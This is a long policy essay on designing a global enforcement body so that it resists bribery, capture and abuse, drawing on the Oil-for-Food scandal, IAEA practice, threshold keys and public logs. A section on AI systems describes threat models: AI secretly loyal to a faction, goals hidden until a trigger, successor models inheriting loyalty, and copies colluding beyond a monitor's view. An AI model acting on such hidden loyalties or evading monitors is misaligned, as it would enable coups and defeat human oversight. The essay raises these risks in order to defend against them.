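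Private companies paid most of the bribes, but some of the people running the programme were also corrupt. The committee found that the programme's head, Benon Sevan, had corruptly received allocations of Iraqi oil. He denied wrongdoing. An inspector working for a UN contractor took a bribe to let tankers load more oil than the UN had approved. This happened only twice, because a tanker's captain alerted the authorities.

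The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) explains why the programme's auditors found so little. The nine UN agencies involved carried out 66 internal audits, fewer than one per agency per year. The external auditors spent about $110,000 on each audit and mainly checked that the financial statements were accurate, which they could be even when the programme had paid inflated invoices. The UN's investigators needed money from the managers they wanted to investigate, and Sevan refused their requests. The investigators mostly waited for complaints, although the UN had no protection for whistleblowers.

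Failure to detect the kickbacks was only part of the problem. Louise Fréchette, the deputy secretary-general, conceded that she had known of them by March 2001, but she, Annan and Sevan never formally reported the scheme to the Security Council. The agencies also had less outside supervision than usual because their money came from Iraqi oil rather than from donors, who normally demand progress reports before giving more. This is another argument against giving the model enforcer an endowment.

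Volcker's findings led to criminal inquiries and indictments in the United States, France and Switzerland, according to The Vindicator's *U.N. says 2,200 gave Iraq illicit kickbacks*. Volcker's committee wanted an independent board responsible for all UN audits and investigations, but the General Assembly created an audit committee that could only advise. In the model enforcer, auditors and investigators should receive a fixed share of the budget that managers cannot change, and should report to all 190 members.

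### Making an inspector expensive to bribe

Rahman's planted violations give inspectors a reason to look, but an inspector who finds a real violation can still take a bribe to keep quiet. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies how to make such bribes more expensive. In its model, an offender gains from a crime and pays a penalty if an inspector reports it, but he can bribe the inspector to destroy the evidence. The inspector loses his job if his employer later catches the lie, so he accepts any bribe larger than his wage multiplied by the chance of being caught.

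Suppose the crime is worth 50 to the offender and the penalty is 100. If every inspector's expected loss from lying is 30, the offender can pay a bribe of slightly more than 30 and keep almost 20. To make the crime pointless with a fixed wage, the employer has to raise the expected loss to 50. If one lie in four comes to light, the wage has to be 200.

The employer can deter bribery with a lower average wage by paying inspectors different amounts and keeping each inspector's wage secret from offenders. In a simple version, half the inspectors expect to lose nothing by taking a bribe and the other half expect to lose 50, so the average is 25. An offender who offers a token bribe has a 50 per cent chance of meeting an inspector who refuses, and the resulting expected penalty of 50 cancels his gain. If he offers slightly more than 50, every inspector accepts, but the bribe uses up his gain.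 If he knew which kind of inspector he faced, he could profit by committing the crime only in front of those who would accept a token bribe.

With this version, the employer is still paying for more deterrence than he needs, because a bribe of 25 would leave the offender on average 12.5 worse off than if he had obeyed the law. The cheapest scheme spreads the inspectors' expected losses between 0 and 50 so that the share who would accept a bribe *b* is 50/(100 − *b*). Any bribe up to 50 then leaves the offender, on average, exactly as well off as if he had obeyed the law.

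| Bribe offered | Inspectors who accept | Expected cost of the bribe | Expected penalty | What remains of the gain of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 83.3% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The average expected loss is the area under the curve 1 − 50/(100 − *x*) from 0 to 50, which is 50 − 50 ln 2, or about 15.3. Ortner and Chassang's general formula, *g* − (*k* − *g*) ln(*k*/(*k* − *g*)) for a gain *g* and a penalty *k*, gives the same number. If one lie in four is discovered, the average wage falls from 200 to about 61.

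Offenders cannot rely on what inspectors say about their own pay, because an inspector with little to lose could demand a larger bribe by pretending to have a lot to lose. A harder problem is that colleagues may resent unequal wages. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny instead of pay, by secretly rechecking some inspectors' work, which does not hurt honest inspectors. Undercover officers have a similar effect. In New York, police posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

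Random pay can also backfire when many inspectors hate lying and only a few would lie for a small bribe. The offender is already unsure which kind he faces, and cutting some wages may make more inspectors willing to take his bribe than raising others makes unwilling. A fixed wage is then better. Comparing the number of reported crimes before and after a change in pay can't show which case applies, because a fall in reports could mean less crime or more bribery.

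For the model enforcer, the larger difficulty is the size of the bribes. Salaries can prevent bribery only if some inspectors stand to lose as much as the offender stands to gain, and no salary is high enough when a state is hiding a plant worth $2 billion. Undercover inspectors who can't be bribed are more useful. If a state caught offering a bribe faces a penalty ten times as large as its gain, one undercover inspector in ten is enough to make bribery unprofitable, even if the other nine would accept any bribe, however small.

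### Protecting people who report misconduct

An inspector's colleagues may know that he is taking bribes but fear that he or his manager will retaliate if they report it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) explain in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-Blowing* that a policy of investigating whenever someone complains, and only then, fails because an investigation proves that somebody talked. A corrupt official can threaten to punish the likely informant if investigators arrive. The threat keeps everyone quiet, so he never has to carry it out.

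If investigators sometimes arrive without a complaint, their arrival is weaker evidence that someone complained. An employee who keeps quiet may be punished anyway, so she gains less by obeying the official's threat. The official must also either retaliate against people who said nothing, which uses up money, effort or loyalty, or let his threat lose its force.

Whether an official tries to silence an informant depends on how much more likely an investigation is after a complaint than without one. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, the official gains 5 from corruption, loses 10 if he is investigated, and loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to an informant. Given the informant's payoffs in that example, he stops trying to silence her if an investigation is at most about 9.7 times as likely after a complaint as without one. An overseer who investigates half of all complaints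 can meet that condition by also investigating about 5 per cent of the officials nobody has complained about. An overseer who investigates every complaint has to investigate about 10 per cent of those officials. Investigating only half of complaints therefore halves the number of innocent people the overseer investigates.

The enforcer should follow up every complaint about a technology that could cause mass harm, rather than ignore half of them. It should also carry out more unprompted checks, which it needs anyway. Prompted and unprompted visits must look alike, because investigators who go straight to one filing cabinet expose the informant.

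Investigators may receive more complaints when they also check without being asked. Until 2004 the British panel that reviewed company accounts acted only on complaints, and received about four a year. It then began checking companies on its own initiative, and complaints averaged 50 a year from 2005 to 2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only suggestive, since other things could explain the rise. UN investigators mostly waited for complaints about the Oil-for-Food programme, and received few, most of them late.

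Protecting honest informants also protects liars, such as an employee with a grudge or an agent of a hostile government. A complaint should therefore lead to an inquiry and never directly to a penalty. To guard against leaks from the complaints office, Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness before anything is recorded. The computer could raise an alert every time someone answers "corrupt" and one time in ten when someone answers "honest", and store only the alert. A clerk who sold the file could not reveal who had complained.

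### When AI systems do the work

People are restrained by the fear of losing their pay, being prosecuted or being exposed. An enforcement arm made up of AI systems might have no salaries to lose and no members willing to expose wrongdoing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use such systems to seize a state.

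They distinguish three dangers. AI workers could be openly loyal to whoever heads an institution. They could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public, and AI systems that help build their successors could pass that loyalty on. Finally, a few insiders could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would let them plan, persuade and attack computer networks far better than anyone who might oppose them.

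With exclusive access, the head of the model enforcer's enforcement arm would have much better AI advisers than the council, the courts or the member states. Hidden loyalty would be worse, because the enforcer could behave perfectly for years before the loyalty affected its actions. Researchers have already built AI models that conceal a goal until a particular cue appears. This shows that hidden goals are possible, but not that testers would usually miss them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect detection to be very hard when the developer is technically far ahead of its overseers. A single enforcer with no competitors could easily get that far ahead.

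AI systems may become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one scenario, a military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The model charter should therefore rank its own text first, the council's orders second and any officer's orders third, and the systems should be trained to follow that ranking.

Their other remedies include independent audits of models, training data and code, and security measures that apply even to senior executives. They want militaries to buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person to control enough of it to stage a coup. An enforcer with a monopoly of force can still use several suppliers and require several key-holders to approve an order. The authors concede that a powerful leader might dismantle many of these protections, though removing some would require other people's consent.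 They also advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a single enforcer claim that their proposal meets this condition.

Developers would have power over the enforcer without holding any office in it. An American court considered a similar kind of power in 2026. Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in February it refused the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses. The Pentagon then declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's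 design" to stop it performing authorised national-security functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The law is not settled. A federal judge in California had found in a parallel case that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

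Whatever the outcome, the dispute raises a problem that the enforcer's designer would also face. A developer that can change a model after delivery could disable or redirect the world's only enforcement arm, and no voter or member state chose that company. But the developer's ability to refuse an abusive use also makes it one of the few outsiders able to restrain the council. The designer could require the developer to hand over each model and give up the power to alter it alone, while writing the forbidden uses into the charter and the model's training. The council would also need to be barred from retraining the model alone, because otherwise nine members could vote to remove the developer's limits.

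## Dividing powers inside the enforcer

If neither the developer nor the council can change the enforcer's AI alone, power over the software is already divided. Designers can divide power across the whole institution in the same way, so that anyone who captures one office still needs help from people in the others.

### Six powers to keep apart

The model enforcer described so far has an inspectorate that looks for violations and an arm that uses force, but its council interprets the prohibition, decides who has broken it and orders the punishment. The table lists six powers that a designer could separate, with a possible holder for each.

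| Power | Possible holder | What the holder could do alone by abusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing detailed rules | The council | Define a rival's ordinary factories as forbidden, or an ally's weapons plant as permitted |
| Detecting violations | The inspectorate | Overlook a plant, invent one, or spy for a government |
| Judging | A panel of judges | Clear a guilty state or condemn an innocent one |
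| Using force | The enforcement arm | Attack without an order, ignore an order, or seize the other offices |
| Spending | An assembly of all 190 members | Starve any office that makes unwelcome findings |
| Appointing | The same assembly, by a different method for each office | Fill the other offices with allies |

Most of these abuses do little harm until another office joins in. A dishonest definition hurts nobody until judges apply it and soldiers act on it. Under this division, destroying a plant would take an inspectors' report, a ruling by the judges that the report proves a violation, 12 votes on the council, and an arm that carries out the order. But an appointing body could take over every other office within a few years, and the arm could do so overnight.

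The classic defence of such arrangements is *The Federalist 51* (Madison, 1788), written to persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed American constitution. Madison argued that written boundaries between departments would not hold by themselves. Each department needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. They also need the legal means and personal motives to resist encroachment. Madison made an exception for the appointment of judges, because they should be chosen for skill and, once in a permanent post, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

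If the 190 members filled every office by the same vote, one bloc with a majority could win all of them. Madison proposed different methods of election for the two chambers of a legislature, and the same remedy would work here. The assembly could elect the council in yearly thirds, choose the head of the inspectorate by a two-thirds vote, and draw the judges by lot from national supreme courts. But Madison also warned against protecting people through a power independent of society, since it might side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. An enforcer that chose its own officers and funded itself from an endowment would be such a power.

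### When separation helps

Separate offices add little protection if they have the same interests, or if each can act without the others. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) finds that dividing power between an executive and a legislature protects voters when the two have conflicting interests but must agree. For example, one body might decide how much tax to raise and another how to spend it. The taxing body then has little reason to raise too much, because it cannot direct the surplus to itself.

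*Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), a companion paper by the same economists, warns that a badly designed separation can leave voters worse off by creating a common-pool problem, in which several bodies draw on one shared resource. Suppose three offices of the enforcer can each commit money from a single budget and share any shortfall equally. An office that spends $90 million on itself bears only $30 million of the cost, so all three will tend to overspend.

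Checks can also make officials easier to bribe. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (2011) tries to explain why voters sometimes remove restraints on their own presidents. In 1999, 72 per cent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that strengthened the president, and voters in Ecuador and Bolivia later did something similar. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik argue that checks limit how much a president can take for himself, which makes him "cheaper to buy". Poor voters who fear that a rich elite will bribe him may therefore prefer to let him enrich himself. Surveys from 18 Latin American countries give this explanation some support.

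In their basic model the president still sets taxes alone, and the legislature limits only what he can take for himself, so the elite has to bribe just one person. The model enforcer would run the same risk if it cut its officers' privileges but left each decision to one of them. If several officers shared each decision, a briber would have to pay more than one of them, and some might refuse.

Requiring agreement also changes how often honest officials make mistakes. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) describes a model by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which two reviewers examine the same proposal. Suppose each reviewer approves 10 per cent of bad proposals and rejects 10 per cent of good ones, and their errors are independent.

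| Rule | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 90% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 81% |
| Either can approve | 19% | 99% |

If each of two bodies is as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one, requiring both approvals is better than requiring only one when (1 − *ν*)*V* > *νW*, where *ν* is the share of proposals that are good, *W* is the gain from a good one and *V* is the loss from a bad one. If nine in ten proposed strikes are justified, requiring both approvals is better only if an unjustified strike does more than nine times as much harm as a justified one does good. That may not be true when the target might be a weapon that could kill millions. But inspectors can bring a rejected case back with better evidence, while nobody can reverse a strike, which favors requiring both approvals. An unnecessary inspection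 does little harm, so either body should be able to order one.

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers work as hard when someone else is also checking. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes university reviews in which adding steps sometimes gave worse results than a single step would have, because reviewers relied on one another. If each of two reviewers relies on the other and carelessly approves 35 per cent of bad proposals, about 12 per cent get past both, which is more than the 10 per cent that one careful reviewer lets through. Planted cases, like those that test the inspectors, would reveal this carelessness.

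### Two inspectorates are harder to buy than one

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting monitoring among several corruptible regulators can make capture harder, because an honest report by one regulator reduces what a briber will pay the others for silence.

In the earlier example, a state hiding a plant could offer the inspectorate favours worth up to $1 billion, and the members would have to match that sum. Suppose instead that two inspectorates investigate separately, each has an even chance of finding the plant, and nobody outside an inspectorate knows what it has found. If the state expects one inspectorate to report honestly, the other's silence will save the plant only half the time, so the state will offer at most $500 million for it. A reward slightly above that is enough to get each inspectorate to report what it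 finds. The members would pay about $500 million on average, compared with $750 million for a single inspectorate that carried out both investigations.

The state might try to bribe both inspectorates, paying for the first one's silence and, half the time, for the second one's as well. This stops being worthwhile once the reward for honesty exceeds about $667 million, which is still a third less than $1 billion.

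If the two inspectorates pool their findings and bargain together, they act as one regulator and the advantage disappears. Laffont concedes this for perfect collusion, but points out that colluding is harder when neither regulator knows what the other knows. The model enforcer could therefore keep the inspectorates' files, staff and buildings apart until both have reported. Laffont also warns against having two bodies supervise each other, since each can trade its silence for the other's. Hurwicz's circle of three guards avoids such direct swaps because no guard watches the one who is watching him.

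Laffont takes another reason to divide the work from Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. If investigators are rewarded only when their evidence leads to a decision, one who has found signs of a weapon has no reason to look for an innocent explanation, which would cost him the reward. The enforcer could give that search to a separate office whose staff are rewarded for finding evidence that clears the accused state.

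### How nuclear inspection divides the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, already separates detection, judgment and punishment. Its inspectors check nuclear material in states that have agreed to let them in, and its Director General reports their findings. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The Board has no forces and must, under the agency's statute, report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which decides on any punishment.

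On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Inspectors had found uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran had not given a technically credible explanation. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Russia and China voted against, but neither could block the finding because no Board member has a veto. The Board supported continued talks between the United States and Iran and put off its report to the Security Council.

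Up to this point the division had worked. Agency staff supplied the evidence and governments judged it in a recorded vote. Iran has since called the Board's resolutions political, a charge that a body made up of governments can hardly avoid. But other states could compare the Board's verdict with the inspectors' separate findings.

The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States, one of the resolution's four sponsors, joined nine days later. The Security Council had authorised neither attack. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They have never seen it, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where it was. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in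 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Meanwhile the diplomatic process moved slowly. In June 2026 the Board regretted that the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's declared nuclear material for a year (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), and again put off the report to the Council. In September, 15 months after the finding, it agreed to send one by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

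On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 Security Council members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The two governments argue that the sanctions ended under the 2015 nuclear deal. France, Britain and Germany had accused Iran of breaking that deal, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025 (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). No court has ruled on the dispute.

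By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). In the previous quarter the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran had also not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

The IAEA separated gathering evidence from judging it, but it could neither make the Council act nor stop two states from acting without the Council. A working single enforcer would remove the second weakness, because no other state would have comparable force. But its own forces could still attack before the judges had ruled, and might destroy the evidence that would have shown whether the attack was justified. The model charter could therefore forbid a strike until inspectors have visited the site or the state has refused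 them entry. It could also set deadlines, so that a finding goes to the council automatically after, say, 30 days, and no majority can hold it back for 15 months.

### Keys that no one person can use

Votes and rulings restrain an armed force only if it obeys them. Threshold control builds the need for consent into the equipment, which works only when at least *k* of *n* separate key-holders take part.

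The internet has relied on such an arrangement since 2010. Digital signatures let a computer check that the address it receives for a website is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from one master key for the root, the top level of the naming system. Anyone who stole this key could forge addresses that passed the check. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, keeps copies in tamper-resistant devices at sites in Virginia and California. Each site has seven volunteers from outside ICANN, and staff can use the key only when at least three of them take part. The volunteers cannot use it alone either, because ICANN's staff control the building and the safes. Seven other volunteers hold pieces of a code for recovering the key from a backup, and at least five of them must take part.

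In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret. To share the number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, you draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7. A single point leaves every crossing possible, because lines of every slope pass through it. Curves of higher degree need more points, so a secret shared with a curve of degree four takes five people to recover. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which stops a single share from leaking anything.

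Suppose seven people each hold a key to the model enforcer's heavy weapons, any five keys are enough to use them, and each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least five are corrupt is about 0.02 per cent (21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷), compared with 10 per cent if one person held the only key. But any three holders can block a lawful order by refusing, and the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 2.6 per cent. If all seven keys were required, one corrupt holder could block a lawful order, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 52 per cent.

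The figure of 0.02 per cent assumes that each holder is corrupted independently of the others. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that captures all seven, such as a coup in the country where they all live or a flaw in the smart cards they all use. The chance that corrupt holders can fire the weapons rises to about 1.02 per cent, and requiring six keys instead of five would lower it only to about 1.00 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a designer gains more by choosing holders in different countries and buying their equipment from different makers than by adding keys.

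Emergencies put pressure on these arrangements. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped most volunteers from travelling, several sent their keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony online. This was done openly and was probably sensible, but it gave one organisation physical control of everything needed for that ceremony. An enforcer will face more alarming emergencies than a missed software update, so its charter should appoint deputy key-holders near each site and forbid anyone from gathering the keys.

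Key-holders should only have to check that the judges have ruled, that 12 council members have voted and that nobody's term has expired, without judging the whole case again. Threshold control protects only weapons that need the keys. An arm of the enforcer with its own workshops could remove the locks or build weapons without them.

### Several AI systems, or AI and people

Seven copies of one AI model would probably all fail together, so giving them the seven keys would return the chance of failure to about 10 per cent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) lists redundancy, institutional diversity and resistance to single points of failure as requirements for a resilient institution. Copies provide redundancy if a computer breaks down, but no diversity. They may also collude more easily than Laffont's separated regulators, because they could often predict each other's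 decisions without exchanging a message that a monitor could intercept.

Models from different developers are better, though they may share training data and therefore mistakes. The testing office can use planted cases to measure how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10 per cent of the planted violations. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1 per cent of the violations. If both miss 6 per cent in the tests, the second model catches only 40 per cent of what the first one misses, instead of 90 per cent. Two models that one company can alter at will should count as one, however different they look in tests.

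Another possibility is to divide powers between AI systems and people. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. It does not claim that AI systems are persons, only that some of them now exercise power in their own right. The proposal assumes the institutions of liberal democracies, which a global enforcer could not take for granted. Separation of powers also works only if the actors' interests conflict, and an AI system may simply share the aims of the enterprise that built it or the state that runs it.

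In the model enforcer, AI systems could help detect violations while people judge the evidence and hold the keys. But if the judges see only an AI system's summary of the evidence, whoever controls that system also controls the verdict. The judges would need the original images and samples, their own experts, and a second system from another developer that looks for innocent explanations.

### When everyone depends on one arm

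Suppose the judges rule a strike unlawful and the enforcer's armed branch carries it out anyway. Nobody else has weapons, so every other office depends on that branch's obedience. Madison recognised a milder version of this problem. He thought it impossible to give each department "an equal power of self defence", and in his republic the legislature was the strongest. He proposed dividing the legislature and strengthening the executive. In a single enforcer, the armed branch is the strongest, so his reasoning suggests dividing it.

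A designer could divide the enforcer by function, giving the weapons to one service, the transport to another and the targeting data to a third. No service could then attack alone. But the three would have to work together every day, and commanders who cooperate on lawful operations could probably cooperate on a coup.

Alternatively, the enforcer could have three complete forces of equal strength, so that any two could defeat the third. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of rebelling over some period, the chance that at least two would rebel is about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single force. However, the chance that at least one would rebel rises to about 14 per cent, so mutinies would be more common, though most would fail. Three forces would also bring back the balance of power and its danger of war, which supporters of a single enforcer want to abolish. While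 the forces fought one another, a violator could finish its weapon.

Defenders of an undivided armed force can reply that its soldiers may refuse orders. Separated powers help soldiers recognise an unlawful order, because a commander who cannot produce the judges' ruling is plainly acting alone. The reply fails if the force consists of autonomous weapons.

The designer could also separate such an arm's weapons from their supplies. If member states made the fuel and spare parts and the arm stored only a month's worth, mutineers would run short after about a month. They would know this, so they would probably start by seizing the factories.

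## Making its decisions, software and commitments open to checking

Member states can cut off a mutinous arm's fuel, and key-holders can refuse to turn their keys, only if they know something is wrong. Much of the model enforcer's work would happen in closed meetings, secret files and computer code. Publishing records does not by itself hold anyone to account, as Bovens argued, but a forum cannot question conduct it does not know about.

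### What to publish, and when

The enforcer could not publish everything. Announcing a surprise inspection in advance would defeat its purpose, and detailed photographs of a captured weapon might teach somebody to build one. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some records than for others, so the charter should set a separate publication rule for each kind.

| Record | What secrecy protects | What secrecy can hide | Possible rule |
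|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Little, apart from the limits of the detectors | Definitions that suit an ally | Publish before they take effect |
| Individual decisions | Surprise, and the safety of the people sent in | Unlawful orders, leniency towards friends | Publish after a fixed delay |
| Evidence | Informants, lawful trade secrets, weapon designs | Weak or invented cases | Show judges everything at once, and publish all but the dangerous details |
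| Software | Flaws that attackers could use | Back doors, hidden loyalties | Publish ordinary code once experts have repaired its flaws, and open AI models to inspectors |
| Budget | The identities of informants | Secret units, favours to suppliers | Publish every year, with a small secret part that auditors can see |

Evidence is the hardest of these to handle. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim came largely from an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence had questioned him, but the CIA had never interviewed him. Germany, which then had a seat on the Council, had reason to doubt him, but most of the other members had no way to check his story. The model enforcer's judges should be able to question such an informant themselves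 before any strike.

### How a public log works

Keeping records secret for a limited time is safer if nobody can alter them in the meantime. The best-tested way to ensure this comes from web security. Browsers rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and browsers let any authority on an approved list vouch for almost any site. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran.

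Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. The logs are append-only: operators can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The logs use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a hash, here 32 bytes long. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is infeasible.

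Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H.

1. The operator hashes each entry.
2. He joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives one hash for AB, one for CD, one for EF and one for GH.
3. He does the same again to get hashes for ABCD and EFGH, and once more to get a single hash for all eight entries, called the root.
4. He signs the root and publishes it.

This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Changing any entry would change the root.

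An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To check C, you hash it yourself and ask the operator for the hashes of D, AB and EFGH. You combine your hash with D's to get CD, then with AB to get ABCD, then with EFGH to get the root, which you compare with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so for a log of about a million entries (2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

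A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If you kept the root from when the log had only four entries, you already have the hash ABCD. The operator sends you the hash EFGH, and you check that the two combine to give the new root. If the operator had rewritten B in the meantime, the result would not match the new root.

Neither proof helps if the operator shows different versions of the log to different people, so users have to compare the roots they have received. Google's Chrome browser also accepts a certificate only if it comes with promises to include it in at least two logs.

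In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, a large certificate authority, had issued a one-day pre-certificate (a preliminary version of a certificate) for google.com under its Thawte brand without Google's knowledge. Google made this public within four days. Symantec said that staff had created it during testing, and an internal review listed 23 such test certificates. Google's engineers found several more in the logs in a few minutes, so Symantec looked again and reported another 164, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. After outsiders found further violations in 2017, Google decided to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business, and in October 2018 Chrome stopped accepting the old certificates.

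The log made Symantec's first account easy to disprove, although it had not stopped the company from issuing the false certificate. The browser makers imposed the penalty, because they could make Symantec's product worthless.

### Orders that nobody can rewrite

The model enforcer could log its orders in a similar way, without revealing them immediately.

1. When the council adopts an order, its clerk attaches a long random number to the text, hashes the two together, and sends the hash to five logs run by states in different blocs.
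2. Each log adds the hash and returns a signed receipt.
3. The key-holders release weapons only if they have receipts from at least three logs.
4. Thirty days later the council publishes the text and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash.

Before a strike, the council could publish a hash of its order combined with a random number, then reveal both afterwards so that others could check them against the hash. If the strike destroyed a hospital, the council could not claim that its order had named the weapons store next door. The random number is necessary because orders are short and predictable. Without it, a government could hash "destroy" followed by the name of each of its plants, and look for a match with the published hash.

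To get weapons released with an order that never reached the public logs, the council would need three log operators to issue false receipts. If each operator independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that at least three are willing is just under 1 per cent.

The council could still log two contradictory orders and publish only the convenient one, so the charter should require it to open every entry. In case the council refuses, the clerk could deposit an encrypted copy of each order and split the key among seven people, any five of whom could open it after 30 days. A sudden rise in the number of entries could also warn a violator of a coming operation, so the clerk could log ten entries every day, adding blanks when there are fewer than ten orders.

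A log cannot reveal an order that a commander gives only by word of mouth. If the order leads to a bombing, damage with no matching log entry is evidence against the commander. Spying leaves no such damage, and the Americans who hid listening devices in UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq would have been very unlikely to log the plan. A log entry also does not show that an order was lawful, and a state that learns of the order after 30 days has lost most of the value of its right to challenge it. The judges therefore need the text of the order immediately.

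### Checking the software

Publishing source code, the instructions as programmers write them, lets outsiders look for back doors and for rules that differ from the charter. A program that checks signatures and dates before releasing a weapon might be only a few hundred lines long. Experts from all 190 states could read it, but they may not. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

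Reproducible builds make it possible to check that the program being run was made from the published code. A compiler translates source code into the program a computer runs, and the translation may contain something extra. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund investigated why logins were taking half a second too long and found a back door in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. A script that activated it was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public code repository. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets an identical file, so several states could compile the enforcer's software separately and compare hashes. Programmers first have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compiling. The computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that the compiler might also insert a back door,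 so the states should also check the compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated one.

Hardware attestation lets someone check remotely which program a computer has loaded. The processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash of the software. An inspector compares that hash with the hash of the approved build. The inspector must trust the manufacturer and know that nobody has tampered with the machine. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal secret keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD processors, in some cases the attestation keys themselves. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and the enforcer would have physical access to its own computers. The enforcer could also run a second set of computers that inspectors didn't know about.

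A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball have different colours, without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Cryptographers do the equivalent with equations. The council could prove that a secret order carries 12 valid signatures without revealing the order or who signed it, but the proof would not show whether anybody had threatened the signatories. Proving a calculation also takes far more computing than doing it, often by a factor of thousands, which makes the method hard to use for large AI models.

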